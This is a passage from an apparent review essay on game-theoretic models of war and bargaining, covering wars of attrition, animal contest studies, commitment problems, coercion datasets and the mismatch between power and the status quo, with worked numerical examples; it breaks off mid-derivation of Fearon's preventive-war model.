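Gieczewski (2023), in *Evolving Wars of Attrition*, gives a more natural reason for unequal sides to keep fighting: conditions may improve. In a price war, for instance, market shares shift in ways that neither firm can predict. Gieczewski assumes that both sides can see the current conditions, and that whatever raises one side's costs lowers the other's. Under these assumptions there is only one equilibrium, in which each side surrenders when conditions become bad enough for it, and both keep fighting in the disputed range of conditions in between.

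One of Gieczewski's examples shows how wide this region can be. The prize is worth 2 to each side, and each side's cost of fighting is 5 per unit of time when conditions are even. Solving for the points of surrender shows that both keep fighting until one side's costs are about 13 percent higher than the other's. If the prize were worth 8, the gap would have to reach about 28 percent. Parity in this model therefore covers a range of cost differences, and the range widens as the stakes rise.

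The band shrinks as conditions become more stable. When conditions hardly change at all, any difference in the ratio of cost to prize makes the weaker side surrender immediately. If the ratios are equal, the sides fight, and their combined costs average half the prize. With prizes of 10 and costs of 1 per unit of time, the fight lasts 2.5 units on average, compared with 5 in Maynard Smith's game. Fights in that game are most likely to end right at the start, whereas in Gieczewski's it usually takes a while for either side's position to become hopeless.

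Changing conditions do not always sustain a fight. Georgiadis, Kim and Kwon (2019), in *The Absence of Attrition in the War of Attrition under Complete Information*, study changes that affect both sides alike, such as a shrinking market. They find that if the sides also differ even slightly in what they get from quitting, equilibria with random quitting disappear. By contrast, Gieczewski's sides keep fighting in the hope that the advantage will change hands.

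In all of these models a side can only stay or leave, but Agastya and McAfee (2006), in *Continuing Wars of Attrition*, let each side choose how hard to fight. Their war is a tug-of-war in which the side that makes more effort in each battle moves the front one step along a track toward its opponent's end. The war ends when the front reaches either end. Both sides prefer an unresolved war to losing, and both care less about results far in the future.

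Effort is lowest toward the middle of the track and rises as either side approaches victory. In the middle, both winning and losing are many battles away, so neither side has much reason to make an effort now. The two may even stop fighting there. For example, suppose the prize for winning is twice as large as the penalty for losing, and crossing the whole track takes so long that discounting reduces a prize to about 14 percent of its value. Then, in one equilibrium, neither side makes any effort in the middle half of the track. Such a conflict may never be settled, but it does no further damage. Whether an even position makes a conflict harder to settle therefore depends on whether "harder" means less likely to end or more damaging.

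Agastya and McAfee's model also avoids the odd result for unequal sides. A side with lower costs can fight harder and is more likely to win. The model also allows for very different stakes, as in a colonial war where defeat would destroy the defenders but not the colonial power. If the defenders would accept almost any cost to avoid losing, the colonial power loses unless it wins at once, but it regains the advantage if its own costs of fighting are low enough. The outcome again depends on how much each side cares relative to what fighting costs it.

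### Contests between animals

Animal contests provide a test that is repeated many times. Maynard Smith predicted that displays should vary widely in length, and that an animal should not reveal how long it intends to continue, because if a threat to stay forever won contests, every animal would make it. A 1968 study of Siamese fighting fish by M. J. A. Simpson fits both predictions fairly well. The fights varied greatly in length, and the eventual winners and losers behaved alike until close to the end.

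Biologists have often found that fights are shorter when one animal is much stronger than the other. This looks like direct evidence that near-equals take longer to settle. The usual explanation is mutual assessment, in which each animal compares itself with its rival and the weaker one leaves once it recognizes that it would lose. A large difference is easier to recognize than a small one.

The same pattern can appear even if the animals learn nothing about each other. *The Association Between Play Fighting and Information Gathering during Subsequent Contests*, a study of domestic pigs, credits Taylor and Elwood with demonstrating this. Suppose each animal fights until it reaches its own limit, which in minutes equals its size. A fight between animals of sizes 10 and 9 lasts nine minutes, and one between sizes 10 and 2 lasts two minutes. But a fight between sizes 3 and 2 also lasts two minutes,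 although those rivals are closely matched. Across many random pairs, fights with large size gaps will be shorter on average because a large gap usually means a small loser.

Taylor and Elwood therefore recommended analyzing winners and losers separately. If each animal fights to its own limit, fights should last longer when the loser is stronger, and the winner's strength should make little difference. If animals compare themselves with their rivals, stronger losers should still mean longer fights, but stronger winners should mean shorter ones. *Modelling animal contests based on spatio-temporal dynamics* adds a test using matched rivals: two strong animals should fight longer than two weak ones if each relies on its own limit, but not if they assess each other. *What Determines the Duration of War?* applies this kind of analysis to wars between states and finds no support for mutual assessment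 there either.

However, in species that injure each other, a stronger winner may also shorten a fight by pushing its rival to the limit faster, even if the rival never judges the winner's strength. To distinguish this from mutual assessment, researchers also look at whether fights escalate in stages, from displays to physical contact.

Massote, Palaoro and colleagues (2025), in *Do lifetime contest costs affect the evolution of assessment strategies?*, combined 80 results from 36 species. They expected animals with dangerous weapons to assess each other, because a weaker animal could then leave before being seriously injured. Instead, animals in species with more harmful contests consistently fought to their own limits, while species with less harmful contests showed no consistent pattern. The researchers suggest that harmful fighting may evolve where losing greatly reduces an animal's chances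 of reproducing, which would make it worth fighting whoever the opponent is.

The biologists in these studies usually measure strength by traits such as body size, which are closer to capability than to how much an animal values the prize. Massote and colleagues also left out experiments that deliberately paired equal rivals, because these cannot show whether size decides who wins. Their results therefore do not rule out an effect of parity, but they suggest that in the most punishing contests the length of a fight depends more on how much the loser can endure than on how close the rivals are in strength.

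## The view that dominance makes agreements unstable

Even if near-equals misjudge each other more easily and hold out longer, they might still be less dangerous than an unequal pair, because neither can demand very much. Wolfers used this argument to defend a balance of power, and Quincy Wright and John Mearsheimer belong to the same school. Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, points out that John Locke already regarded a great imbalance as almost a state of war, because the weaker party cannot know what the stronger one intends. Thomas Hobbes, by contrast, thought that only a tremendous inequality of power could keep the peace.

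In the baseline model, B accepts whatever a stronger A demands, so the argument about restraint does not by itself show that dominance causes conflict. A larger demand leads to conflict only if something also makes B less willing to accept it. Fearon suggests that B is less willing because it fears what A will demand next.

### Concessions that feed further demands

Fearon considers a prize, such as territory, that adds to the power of whoever holds it. In each period A proposes a division, and B either accepts it or fights. The winner of a war keeps everything forever. A's chance of winning depends on how much territory it held in the previous period, because it takes time to turn new land into military strength. If B accepts a demand, it keeps the rest for that period but is weaker in the next.

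Suppose A's chance of winning a war equals its share of the territory, so p(x) = x. War would cost B a tenth of the value of holding all the territory forever, and both sides value next period's gains at 0.9 of this period's. Each side starts with half the territory.

If land had no effect on power, A would demand 0.6 immediately and then stop, as in the baseline model. When land does affect power, B is much more reluctant to give it up, and A can take only 0.01 in the first period. But this makes A slightly stronger, so it can take another 0.01 in the next period, and so on. A reaches 0.6 after ten periods and has everything after fifty. B never fights, because no single loss is large enough to justify a war.

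The process stops only when B's share is no more than its expected payoff from war, because A then can't take more without provoking one. That never happens in this example. Each slice reduces B's share and its expected payoff from war by the same amount, so the share is always 0.1 higher and A can always take a little more.

The result changes if land has only half as much effect on the odds, so that p(x) = 0.25 + 0.5x. A now takes smaller and smaller slices, and its share approaches 0.7. With that share, A would win a war with probability 0.6, and B's payoff from fighting would be 0.3, equal to its share. If A had started with 0.9, B's payoff from fighting would have been 0.2, twice its share, and A would have had to give up land until its own share approached 0.7. Almost any starting point leads to the same division. Fearon calls this case defense dominance, because even a fairly small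 state has a reasonable chance of defending itself.

Under offense dominance, small gains in territory greatly affect the odds of winning. Let p(x) = 2x − 0.5, up to a maximum of 1. Each slice now reduces B's fighting payoff by more than it reduces B's share, and A takes everything in 26 periods. The division could stay at 0.4, but the slightest change would upset it. B loses everything if A starts above 0.4, while an A that starts below it has to keep making concessions, even though A makes all the offers.

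Fearon shows that this pattern holds no matter who makes the offers, provided that either side can choose to fight in any period and that territory keeps moving in one direction. If war would also reduce A's payoff by 0.1, neither side would fight to change a division between 0.4 and 0.6, so such a division could last. Once A has more than 0.6, any peaceful sequence of deals leaves B with a tenth of the territory or less. This strongly supports the balance-of-power school, but only where small gains bring large advantages, and only on how long a settlement lasts, not on whether fighting breaks out.

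### How a moderate imbalance can lead to war

War becomes possible in Fearon's model when A cannot take territory in small pieces. Some territory cannot be divided, and some gives its holder a sudden military advantage. Fearon mentions the Golan Heights and land on the far side of a river or mountain range.

Suppose A holds 0.65 of the territory under offense dominance and would win a war with probability 0.8. Its payoff from war is 0.7, so it would rather fight than keep what it has. The smallest piece B can hand over is a ridge worth 0.1. If B gave up the ridge and A then stopped, A would have 0.75 and B would have 0.25, while they would get only 0.7 and 0.1 from war. But once A held the ridge, it would be certain to win any war and could demand everything in the next period. B would keep a quarter of the territory for one more period and then have nothing. That is worth only 0.025 to B,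 less than the 0.1 it would get from war, so B fights.

This commitment problem does not arise if each side holds half, because A's fighting payoff is then 0.4, less than the 0.5 it already has. Nor does it arise if A holds 0.95 and is sure to win, since a war would cost more than the remaining land is worth. Fearon concludes that moderate imbalances are dangerous, while rough equality and extreme inequality are peaceful. That would explain why each school can find cases in its favor. The conclusion assumes that the two sides are equally good at turning land into military strength, and that power does not also shift for outside reasons such as economic growth.

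Weak states may still do better to give way. In Fearon's model, when A can take thin slices, B's best response is to give way every time. Treisman (2004) likewise argues that the common presumption against appeasement is far too strong.

### Why weak states refuse strong ones

A concession can also invite further demands by giving B a reputation for giving in, even if it leaves B's military strength intact. Sechser (2010) uses this idea in *Goliath's Curse* to explain why great powers' threats so often fail. The challenger could compensate the target by demanding less or offering something in return, but Sechser argues that strong challengers tend to underestimate how much compensation is needed.

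The main example is Finland in 1939. Stalin demanded territory and bases to protect Leningrad from a possible German attack. Finland was far weaker but refused, and the Soviet Union invaded. Finland eventually gave up more land than Stalin had first demanded, but the war killed perhaps 127,000 Soviet soldiers.

A model in Sechser's later chapter, *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion*, shows how such a refusal can make sense. Suppose A would win a war with probability 0.7, and B's cost of fighting is either 0.05 or 0.15, but A doesn't know which. In a single dispute, a B with the higher cost will concede up to 0.85. Now suppose the two will have a second dispute over something worth half as much. If B concedes 0.85 in the first, A learns that B's cost is high and will demand 0.85 again. If B fights, A will conclude that B's cost is low and demand only 0.75. The lower demand is worth 0.05 to B,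 so the most B will concede in the first dispute falls to 0.80. If A overlooks this and demands 0.85, B will fight.

Sechser's chapter also gives a reason for strong states to take more risks. Power lowers the cost of war for the side that has it and raises the cost for its opponent. In the earlier example where A was unsure of B's cost, A's best demand carried a 25 percent risk of war. If greater power halves A's cost to 0.05 and raises the upper limit of B's cost from 0.2 to 0.3, the risk rises to 42 percent. The strong side does better on average, even though its threats fail more often.

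The evidence comes from the dataset in *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser 2011), which records 210 cases of one state explicitly demanding that another change the status quo or face military force. The target complied fully in 41 percent of cases. Challengers that spent more on their military than the target succeeded 36 percent of the time, and the others succeeded 60 percent. When only the challenger had nuclear weapons, the success rate was 18 percent, compared with 46 percent in all other cases.

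Sechser warns that these simple comparisons are no substitute for a fuller analysis. A critic on the political science blog Duck of Minerva finds it implausible that military weakness could be such an asset. The success rates could differ even if weakness is no advantage, because a weak state may threaten only when it has special reason to expect success, while a dominant state may often get what it wants without an explicit threat, and the dataset leaves those cases out. Strong states may also ask for too much. *Introduction for Coercion, Survival, and War* attributes some failures to demands so severe that conceding them would endanger the target. The group with the higher success rate also includes both near-equals and challengers much weaker than their targets, so the figures do not directly test the effect of parity.

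Scholars also disagree about why targets refuse. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro argue in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* that a weak state may resist because it expects more demands whatever it does, not because it hopes to look tough. Power makes a state's threats more believable but its promises to stop making demands less so. Suppose B would get 0.1 by fighting and keep 0.2 by accepting A's demand. If B thinks A is more likely than not to take the rest later, it does better to fight now. Cebul and colleagues asked Americans to imagine a confrontation with China. When the scenario made China more powerful, respondents found its threats more credible and its assurances less so. The public's reaction to a hypothetical crisis is only indirect evidence about governments, but it supports the mechanism.

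### Equals lose more by fighting

The baseline model assumes that fighting costs the same at parity as under preponderance. This is unlikely if each side chooses how hard to fight. Economists often study such choices with a Tullock contest, in which a side's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. Let the prize be worth 1, and let each unit of effort cost A an amount a and B an amount b. If A's effort is X and B's is Y, A wins with probability X/(X + Y). Each side adds effort until the last unit raises its chance of winning by exactly what it costs:

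Y/(X + Y)² = a and X/(X + Y)² = b.

Adding these gives X + Y = 1/(a + b), so X = b/(a + b)² and Y = a/(a + b)². Multiplying each side's effort by its cost shows that both spend ab/(a + b)². Together they spend

2ab/(a + b)².

The two sides spend about 49 percent of the prize if their costs are 4 and 5, but about 35 percent if their costs are 2 and 7. Closely matched sides spend more because extra effort changes the odds most when the contest is close. A side that is far ahead has little to gain from more effort, and a side that is far behind would need too much effort to catch up.

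Parity therefore makes a fight more wasteful, but that waste also gives the sides more to gain by settling. When the costs are 4 and 5, both sides prefer a deal to a fight if A gets between 0.31 and 0.80 of the prize. When the costs are 2 and 7, that range narrows to between 0.60 and 0.95.

The wider range also weakens the earlier argument that errors about strength do more harm between near-equals. In this contest A wins with probability p = b/(a + b), and total spending, which equals the width of the bargaining range, is 2p(1 − p). If both sides overrate their relative strength by the same small percentage, their estimates of p differ by about 2p(1 − p) times that percentage. This disagreement is largest at parity, but so is the bargaining range, and the disagreement takes up about the same share of the range at any balance of power.

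All of this assumes that the sides can settle before they spend anything. In practice, states buy weapons and litigants hire lawyers before they negotiate, partly to get better terms.

### Why a strong side may prefer to fight

In *Bargaining and Conflict with Up-front Investments*, Schaller and Skaperdas (2019) show that early spending on preparation can make a strong side prefer conflict even when both sides know everything about each other. Each side first pays for preparation, which makes any later fighting effort more effective. If they settle, they save the cost of the later effort and divide that saving equally, but they cannot recover what they spent on preparation.

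The table compares equal sides with a case in which A's effort counts three times as much as B's, perhaps because a court favors A. Both sides have the same costs, and each side's total effort is its fighting effort times the square root of its preparation. All amounts are shares of the prize.

| | Equal sides settle | Equal sides fight | Unequal sides settle | Unequal sides fight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
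| A's preparation | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.094 | 0.081 |
| B's preparation | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.094 | 0.009 |
| Fighting effort by each side | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.09 |
| A's share or chance of winning | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.9 |
| A's payoff after costs | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.656 | 0.729 |
| B's payoff after costs | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.156 | 0.001 |

When the sides are equal, both do much better by settling, but in the unequal case A does better by fighting. If B expects to negotiate, it prepares as much as A does, because preparation gets it better terms. If B expects a fight it will probably lose, it hardly prepares at all, and A can win with little effort. With these parameter values, A prefers to fight once its effort counts more than about 2.3 times as much as B's.

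Some deals would still leave both sides better off than fighting. If they prepared as they do for a settlement but gave A 0.85 of the prize, A would end up with 0.756 and B with 0.056. They can't make such a deal because B can't commit in advance to accepting the terms. A also has to commit to fighting before B prepares. Once both have prepared for a fight, they would gain by calling it off and giving A 0.9, but B would have prepared more if it had expected that. Schaller and Skaperdas distinguish this from a long-term commitment problem, but both problems depend on promises that the sides cannot make.

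The result also depends on how the sides bargain. If the weaker side can make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, the stronger side almost always prefers to fight, even if its advantage is slight. Conflict can therefore occur without dominance when the terms on offer do not match the sides' strength. Experiments have given mixed results, although one in Munich found more conflict between unequal players when they had to negotiate the division themselves.

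### When a dominant side can tie its own hands

If B refuses because it fears the next demand, A has a reason to limit its own freedom. In the example of the ridge, A could take B's remaining 0.25 once it held the ridge. A's promise to stop is believable only if A would lose more than 0.25 by breaking it. An institution can impose such a loss if A cannot easily control or ignore it. It could be a court that A needs for other purposes or an alliance that would turn against A. The sides might also remove the temptation by demilitarizing the ridge, if B could be confident of noticing a violation in time.

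A reputation for restraint can have the same effect, and Cebul and colleagues found that it made China's assurances more credible to their respondents. But this reputation requires a record of stopping when others comply, which a newly dominant side may not have. It also gives A a reason to keep its word only if A will need others' trust later, and a side powerful enough to need no one's cooperation has little to lose by breaking a promise.

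Sechser (2018), in *Reputations and Signaling in Coercive Bargaining*, examines more than 200 threats and finds support for the idea that states give in more readily when they do not expect further challenges. But *Threats and Assurances in Crisis Bargaining* presents a model in which assurances against such challenges matter only when war would result without them.

*The Art of Coercion*'s subject, the difficulty of making punishment depend on the target's behavior, is clearest in actual negotiations.

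*The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, the book's conclusion, contrasts several cases. In 1941 Japan offered concessions to end an American oil embargo, and President Roosevelt responded by adding conditions. Japanese leaders decided the pressure would continue whatever they did and chose war against a much stronger country. In 2003 Libya agreed to give up its nuclear program after the United States and Britain had spent months keeping out people who might have wrecked a deal. They also told Libya what they already knew about the program, so it had less reason to fear new punishment for admitting to it.

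In 2011 the United States joined a military intervention against Muammar Qaddafi's government, which Cebul and colleagues describe as arguably breaking an earlier US assurance to Libya. Yet Iran accepted limits on its nuclear program in 2015, after the Obama administration separated its nuclear demands and the related sanctions from disputes over missiles and foreign policy. A powerful state with a poor record of keeping promises can therefore still reach a deal if it ties each punishment to a specific demand and can lift that punishment separately.

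## The view that power must match what each side already has

In Powell's 1996 model, the risk of war depends on the gap between a side's power and its status quo share, which is what it holds before bargaining starts. A dominant side may already hold nearly everything it could win by fighting, so it would have little reason to threaten anyone. A side that has only equal power but holds very little has much more to gain from a war.

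### How the bargaining works

Powell adds a status quo to the baseline model. A starts with a share q of the territory and B with 1 − q, and they take turns proposing a new division. The side that receives an offer can accept it, attack, or reject it and make a counteroffer in the next period. Until they agree or fight, each side receives the benefits of its current share. War has the same payoffs as in the baseline model. Both sides know A's chance of winning, p, but neither knows the other's cost of fighting (a for A and b for B).

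Powell calls a side dissatisfied if it would rather fight than keep its share. For A this means p − a > q, so p must exceed q by more than a. For B it means 1 − p − b > 1 − q, so q must exceed p by more than b. Both cannot be true, so at most one side is dissatisfied. (This depends on the two agreeing about p. If A put its own chance at 0.7 and B put A's chance at 0.3, both could be dissatisfied with half.)

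If p is larger than q, only A might be dissatisfied. B cannot get more by threatening war, because A knows that B prefers the status quo to fighting. A's threat, however, may be genuine. If B knew A's cost, it would offer A exactly p − a and avoid war.

Powell shows that when B does not know A's cost of fighting, a dissatisfied A never makes a counteroffer. B will not concede more than the most resolute A it could be facing would get by fighting. That A would gain nothing by waiting for such an offer, and in the meantime it would live with a share it likes less than war, so it does better to attack at once. A counteroffer therefore reveals that A is unwilling to fight, and B then concedes nothing. An A that is unwilling to fight knows this and accepts any offer above q.

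B's first offer is thus effectively final, although the rules allow endless bargaining. B could rule out war by offering p, which would satisfy A even if fighting would do A no harm. But B usually risks offering slightly less, because that leads to war only if fighting would do A almost no harm, and B keeps more in every other case.

Powell works out the result when each side thinks the other's cost could equally well be anything from 0 to 1. If B's offer falls short of p by m, A attacks whenever its cost is below m, which happens with probability m. B expects

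(1 − m)(1 − p + m) + m(1 − p − b) = 1 − p + m(1 − b) − m²

and would do best with m = (1 − b)/2. But A can keep q simply by refusing, so B cannot get away with offering less than q, and m can't exceed p − q.

Suppose p = 0.7 and q = 0.5. If B's cost is 0.8, B offers 0.6 and runs a 10 percent risk of war. If B's cost is 0.2, B would like to offer only 0.3, which is less than A already has, so B concedes nothing and runs a 20 percent risk. B concedes nothing whenever its cost is below 0.6. When its cost is higher, the risk averages 10 percent. The overall probability of war is therefore 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.16.

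If d is the distance between p and q, the general formula is

probability of war = d − d² for d up to 1/2, and 1/4 for any larger d.

If B never conceded anything, A would attack whenever its cost was below d, which happens with probability d. B's concessions reduce this risk by d².

### When parity is the dangerous state

When two equally powerful sides each hold half, there is no gap between power and shares, so the risk of war is zero. If A's chance of winning rises to 0.7 while the shares stay equal, the risk is 0.16. Both results fit the balance-of-power school's expectations, but the case where A holds only a third does not. At parity, the gap is then 1/6 and the risk is about 0.14, whereas the risk would be zero if A's chance of winning were also one third. An outsider who armed A from that point until the two sides were equal would create a risk of war where there had been none.

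The preponderance school's view is no more accurate, because dominance is safe only if the dominant side already holds most of the prize. When the shares are equal, the risk rises to 0.25 as one side becomes certain to win.

Parity has a small advantage if we know nothing about the shares. If q is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the formula gives an average risk of about 0.17 when p = 0.5 and 0.21 when p = 1, because an even balance can never be very far from the existing division. But strong states tend to hold more than weak ones, and the closer that link is, the less useful this average is.

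The model also suggests another reading of Blainey's history. Powell notes that the result echoes Robert Gilpin, who traced great wars to a growing mismatch between power and the division of benefits that the victor of the previous great war had imposed. A decisive victory lets the winner set terms that fit the new balance of power. On this reading, the peace that follows depends on those terms, and agreement about who is stronger is not enough. Blainey's cases fit both accounts because a crushing victory usually settles both who is stronger and how benefits are divided.

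Powell's main result, that the risk of war is lowest where power matches shares, holds whatever the sides believe about costs, as long as neither is risk-seeking. When p and q are equal, neither side can expect to gain by fighting. If both sides know that war would cost each of them at least 0.1, any gap between p and q of up to 0.1 is also safe.

The rest of the curve depends on the assumed costs. If costs lie between 0.1 and 1, the risk levels off at about 0.15. If they lie between 0 and 0.2, it again levels off at 0.25, but at a gap of only 0.1, beyond which further changes in power make no difference. The figure of 0.16 is therefore an illustration, not an estimate for any real dispute.

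Dislike of risk widens the safe zone as well as the bargaining range. In the earlier square-root example, it widens the safe zone most when the two sides are equally powerful, so sides that dislike risk can accept a division further out of line with their power when they are equals than when one is stronger.

### Why an ultimatum gives a different answer

Fearon's contrary result, that power makes no difference to the risk of war, comes from a 1992 conference paper, *War, Relative Power, and Private Information*. As Powell explains, that paper is about a military fait accompli, in which one side changes the status quo on its own and the other can only accept the change or go to war to reverse it. Fearon used the same game in 1995.

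The difference is clearest when each side's power matches its share. Suppose A and B each hold half the territory, each is equally likely to win a war, and both know that fighting would lower each side's payoff by 0.1. In Powell's model nothing happens, because A would have to threaten a war that it does not want. In Fearon's, A seizes another tenth of the territory without making a threat and leaves B to decide whether to start a war. B still has 0.4, which is also its expected payoff from fighting, so it lets A keep the land. If A is unsure how much fighting would lower B's payoff, it may seize too much and cause a war, even though both were satisfied beforehand.

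The size of the grab depends on p and on the costs, but not on what B held before, so the two effects of power cancel, as they did in the baseline model. They stop cancelling only when A is so strong that it demands everything. Its demand then cannot grow, so additional strength makes B less likely to resist.

*Partial Information and the Puzzle of War*, a mathematics lecture, analyzes this game with B's cost spread evenly between 0 and 1. In the lecture, an A with a cost of a runs a risk of (1 − a)/2 when it demands less than everything and 1 − p when it demands everything. Averaging over A's possible costs gives the last row of the table.

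| Probability of war when A's chance of winning is | 1/3 | 1/2 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiation, A holds 1/2 | 0.14 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| Negotiation, A holds 1/3 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Ultimatum from A, whatever the shares | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.09 |

The two models are closer than they look, because Powell's formula gives exactly the ultimatum figures if the responding side starts with nothing. In a negotiation, a side that refuses an offer keeps its share, which limits how little its opponent can offer, but a fait accompli removes that limit.

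Which model applies therefore depends on whether one side can take what it wants without the other's cooperation. A state can sometimes occupy an island before anyone resists, and a faction that controls parliament can pass a law. In those cases, a good match between power and what each side already has offers little protection. It offers more when nothing can change unless both sides sign a treaty or approve a budget.

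### Whether a mismatch has to be risky

Leventoğlu and Tarar (2008) point out in *Does Private Information Lead to Delay or War in Crisis Bargaining?* that Powell's result that a dissatisfied side never haggles comes from one of his model's rules. A side can attack only in a period when its opponent makes the offer. When A makes the offer, B has all the bargaining leverage because it knows A cannot attack until the next period. Suppose each side has an even chance of winning (p = 0.5), each side's cost of fighting is 0.2, and A holds 0.1. If both sides know these numbers and value next period's gains at 0.9 of this period's, A would ask for only 0.28 on its turn, although war is worth 0.3 to it.

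Leventoğlu and Tarar let either side attack in any period. A can then back up a counteroffer with the threat of an immediate war, so it has a reason to make one. In an example with the same odds and shares, B thinks there is a one-in-four chance that A's cost of fighting is 0.1 and a three-in-four chance that it is 0.3, so A's payoff from fighting is either 0.4 or 0.2.

In one equilibrium, B offers 0.21 and a resolute A attacks, so the risk of war is 25 percent. In another, A expects that if it rejects a low offer, it could get 0.7 in the next period, the most B would give up to avoid war. B therefore offers 0.64 at once, which is worth as much to A as waiting for 0.7. A accepts the offer regardless of its cost of fighting, so there is no risk of war. Power, shares and uncertainty are the same in both equilibria, and the outcomes differ only because the sides expect different things to happen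 if A rejects an offer.

The peaceful outcome requires A to be patient. A resolute A that valued next period's gains at less than half of this period's would rather fight than wait, even for 0.7. Leventoğlu and Tarar suggest that leaders who may soon lose office are this impatient, and that slow communications or an opponent's mobilization can have the same effect. They argue that the peaceful equilibrium is more plausible when A is patient.

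Real crises often involve haggling. In 1911 Germany sent a gunboat to Morocco and demanded the whole French Congo in return for accepting French control of Morocco. After several rounds of offers, Germany settled for much less, without a war. Such cases count against the prediction that a rejected offer means war. But they are consistent with Powell's main result, because two satisfied sides still leave the status quo alone in Leventoğlu and Tarar's model. A mismatch between power and possessions makes war possible, and its likelihood then depends on how the sides can bargain.

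### Military power and political power

The same idea applies inside a country, where a group's share depends largely on its political position. In *A Theory of Power Wars*, Herrera, Morelli and Nunnari (2019) distinguish military power, a side's chance of winning a war, from political power, its share of resources in peacetime. They credit earlier work by Darren Filson and Suzanne Werner with the basic idea that a mismatch between the two leads to war.

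In the simplest version of the model, the sides cannot bargain, and either may attack. The cost of war is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1, and both sides know it. The side whose military power exceeds its political power attacks if the gap between the two kinds of power is larger than the cost, so the probability of war equals the gap. With a gap of 0.2, the probability is 0.2, compared with 0.16 in Powell's model, where concessions prevent some of the wars.

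Their example is Yemen. The Houthis had significant military strength but had long held little political power. Their military strength grew when parts of the armed forces loyal to the former president Ali Abdullah Saleh sided with them. The civil war began in 2014. President Hadi's government also faced a separatist movement in the south and could not make concessions to one group without upsetting the other. The case illustrates why a visible mismatch can persist, although a single war that fits the theory is a weak test of it.

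Herrera and colleagues then add a second period, in which the winner of a first-period war has more of both kinds of power. A perfect match now removes the risk of war only if the two sides are also equal. Suppose A has 0.8 of both. It expects no immediate gain from war, but it would probably win and so have a larger share in the next period. If a war shifts each kind of power by half of what the weaker side has, and A values the next period at 0.9 of this one, A attacks when the cost is below 0.054. The risk of war is then about 5 percent, compared with zero if each side had half of both. In this model, the risk with a perfect match never exceeds one in eight, and it is highest when the stronger side has three quarters of both kinds of power. This gives the balance-of-power school some support, but inequality raises the risk much less than a large mismatch does.

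Bargaining does not remove the effect of a mismatch if the side in power is unsure how strong its challenger is. When the challenger's share is only slightly too small, a weak challenger often has no reason to protest, so a protest is a sign of strength and the side in power takes it seriously. When the share is far too small, weak and strong challengers both protest, so the side in power can't tell them apart. If it thinks strong challengers are rare enough, it makes a low offer that a strong challenger would refuse.

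Herrera and colleagues also consider whether a war continues into the second period. A victory can make the mismatch worse. Suppose A has a 0.6 chance of winning but only a tenth of the political power. If a war again shifts each kind of power by half of what the weaker side has, a victory raises A's chance of winning the next war to 0.8 but its political power only to 0.15. The gap grows from 0.5 to 0.65, so another war becomes more likely.

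In a version where the winner chooses the new political shares and military power stays fixed, the winner takes a larger share than its military power would justify. It limits how much extra it takes because a larger share also makes a second war more likely. Its best choice is a share equal to its chance of winning plus one third. Between equals, the winner therefore takes five sixths of the resources, and the probability of a second war is one third. If A would win with probability 0.9, it can take only an extra tenth before it has everything, and the probability of a second war is about 12 percent. So even if a mismatch determines whether war breaks out, parity can make the war last longer.

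### When uncertainty depends on power

In these examples, how unsure each side is about the other does not depend on the balance of power. Reed (2003), in *Information, Power, and War*, argues instead that sides know least about each other's private circumstances when they are close to parity, which makes conflict more likely there. The earlier point was that the same doubt about strength matters more between near-equals, and Reed adds that the doubt is also larger.

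Powell's model shows how much this could matter. Suppose two pairs have the same gap of 0.4 between A's probability of winning a war and the share it already holds. In the equal pair, A would win with probability 0.5 and holds 0.1. In the unequal pair, A would win with probability 0.9 and holds 0.5. The equals know only that the other side's cost of fighting lies between 0 and 1, while the unequal sides know that it lies between 0.25 and 0.75, so the average cost is the same. The probability of war is 0.24 for the equals and zero for the unequal pair, because B in the unequal pair has so little to gain by risking a smaller offer that it always offers enough to satisfy A even if A's cost is only 0.25. The equals could still be in more danger even if their gap were smaller.

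Powell found that a perfect match between power and what each side already has is safe even if costs and uncertainty vary with power. If Reed is right, parity makes a mismatch more dangerous but does not cause war where there is no mismatch.

That conclusion holds only for uncertainty about costs. If A has private information about its strength, the relevant comparison is between A's share and what A knows about its own chances of winning. Suppose A holds half and fighting costs each side 0.1. B thinks there is a 20 percent chance that A would win with probability 0.7 and an 80 percent chance that A would win with probability 0.45. A's average chance of winning is therefore 0.5, equal to its share. But a strong A would get 0.6 from fighting, after costs, so it will fight unless B concedes 0.1. If B can make only one offer, conceding 0.1 would leave it with 0.4, while conceding nothing is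 worth 0.44 on average. B therefore concedes nothing, and there is a one-in-five chance of war even though power and shares match as far as B can tell.

### What the models leave out

Applying Powell's formula to a real dispute requires knowing how much each side values what it already has. Powell suggests that studies of parity and war contradict each other partly because most of them ignore this, but offers no way to measure it. Herrera and colleagues compare how troops were divided between neighboring countries with how economic output was divided, using data from 1960 to 2006, and find that conflict was more likely where the two divisions differed most. They present this only as a correlation. Economic output is also a poor measure of what a country gains from its current arrangement with a particular neighbor, since a rich country can still feel cheated over a border.

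Powell's model has only two sides, so it cannot be used to test the argument that an even distribution of power keeps the peace by making it easier for other states to form a coalition against an aggressor. It also covers only one dispute over one prize, and changing the shares does not affect power. Giving A more territory therefore closes the gap between A's power and A's share. In Fearon's model, territory adds to its owner's strength, so the same concession could raise A's chance of winning by more than it raised A's share, and so widen the gap.

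Powell also keeps p fixed, which leaves open how a mismatch arises. Once A accepts an offer, it prefers its new share to war, so the division becomes dangerous again only if something changes what one side could win by fighting.

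## Agreements made while power is shifting

A side that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise not to reopen a deal later, so its declining rival has a reason to fight now, while the rival's odds are still good. Political scientists call this preventive war, as distinct from preemptive war, in which a side strikes because it expects an attack at any moment. Preventive war depends on how power is changing, so it can break out at parity, under preponderance or anywhere in between.

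### Why a declining side may fight now

Fearon showed in 1995 that this can happen even when both sides know all the facts. Suppose A and B are in dispute over a prize that yields 1 per period. Each side values next period's returns at 0.9 of this period's, so holding the whole prize forever is worth 10. A war would destroy a fifth of all returns, leaving 8 for the winner. A would win with probability w if it fought now, but only with probability v if it fought in any later period. In each period B demands a share, and A either accepts or fights.

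Fighting now is worth 8w to A. If A waits, the most B can offer this period is the whole prize, which is worth 1. From the next period on, B will leave A only what A could then get by fighting. That is 8v, or 7.2v as seen from today. A therefore fights if

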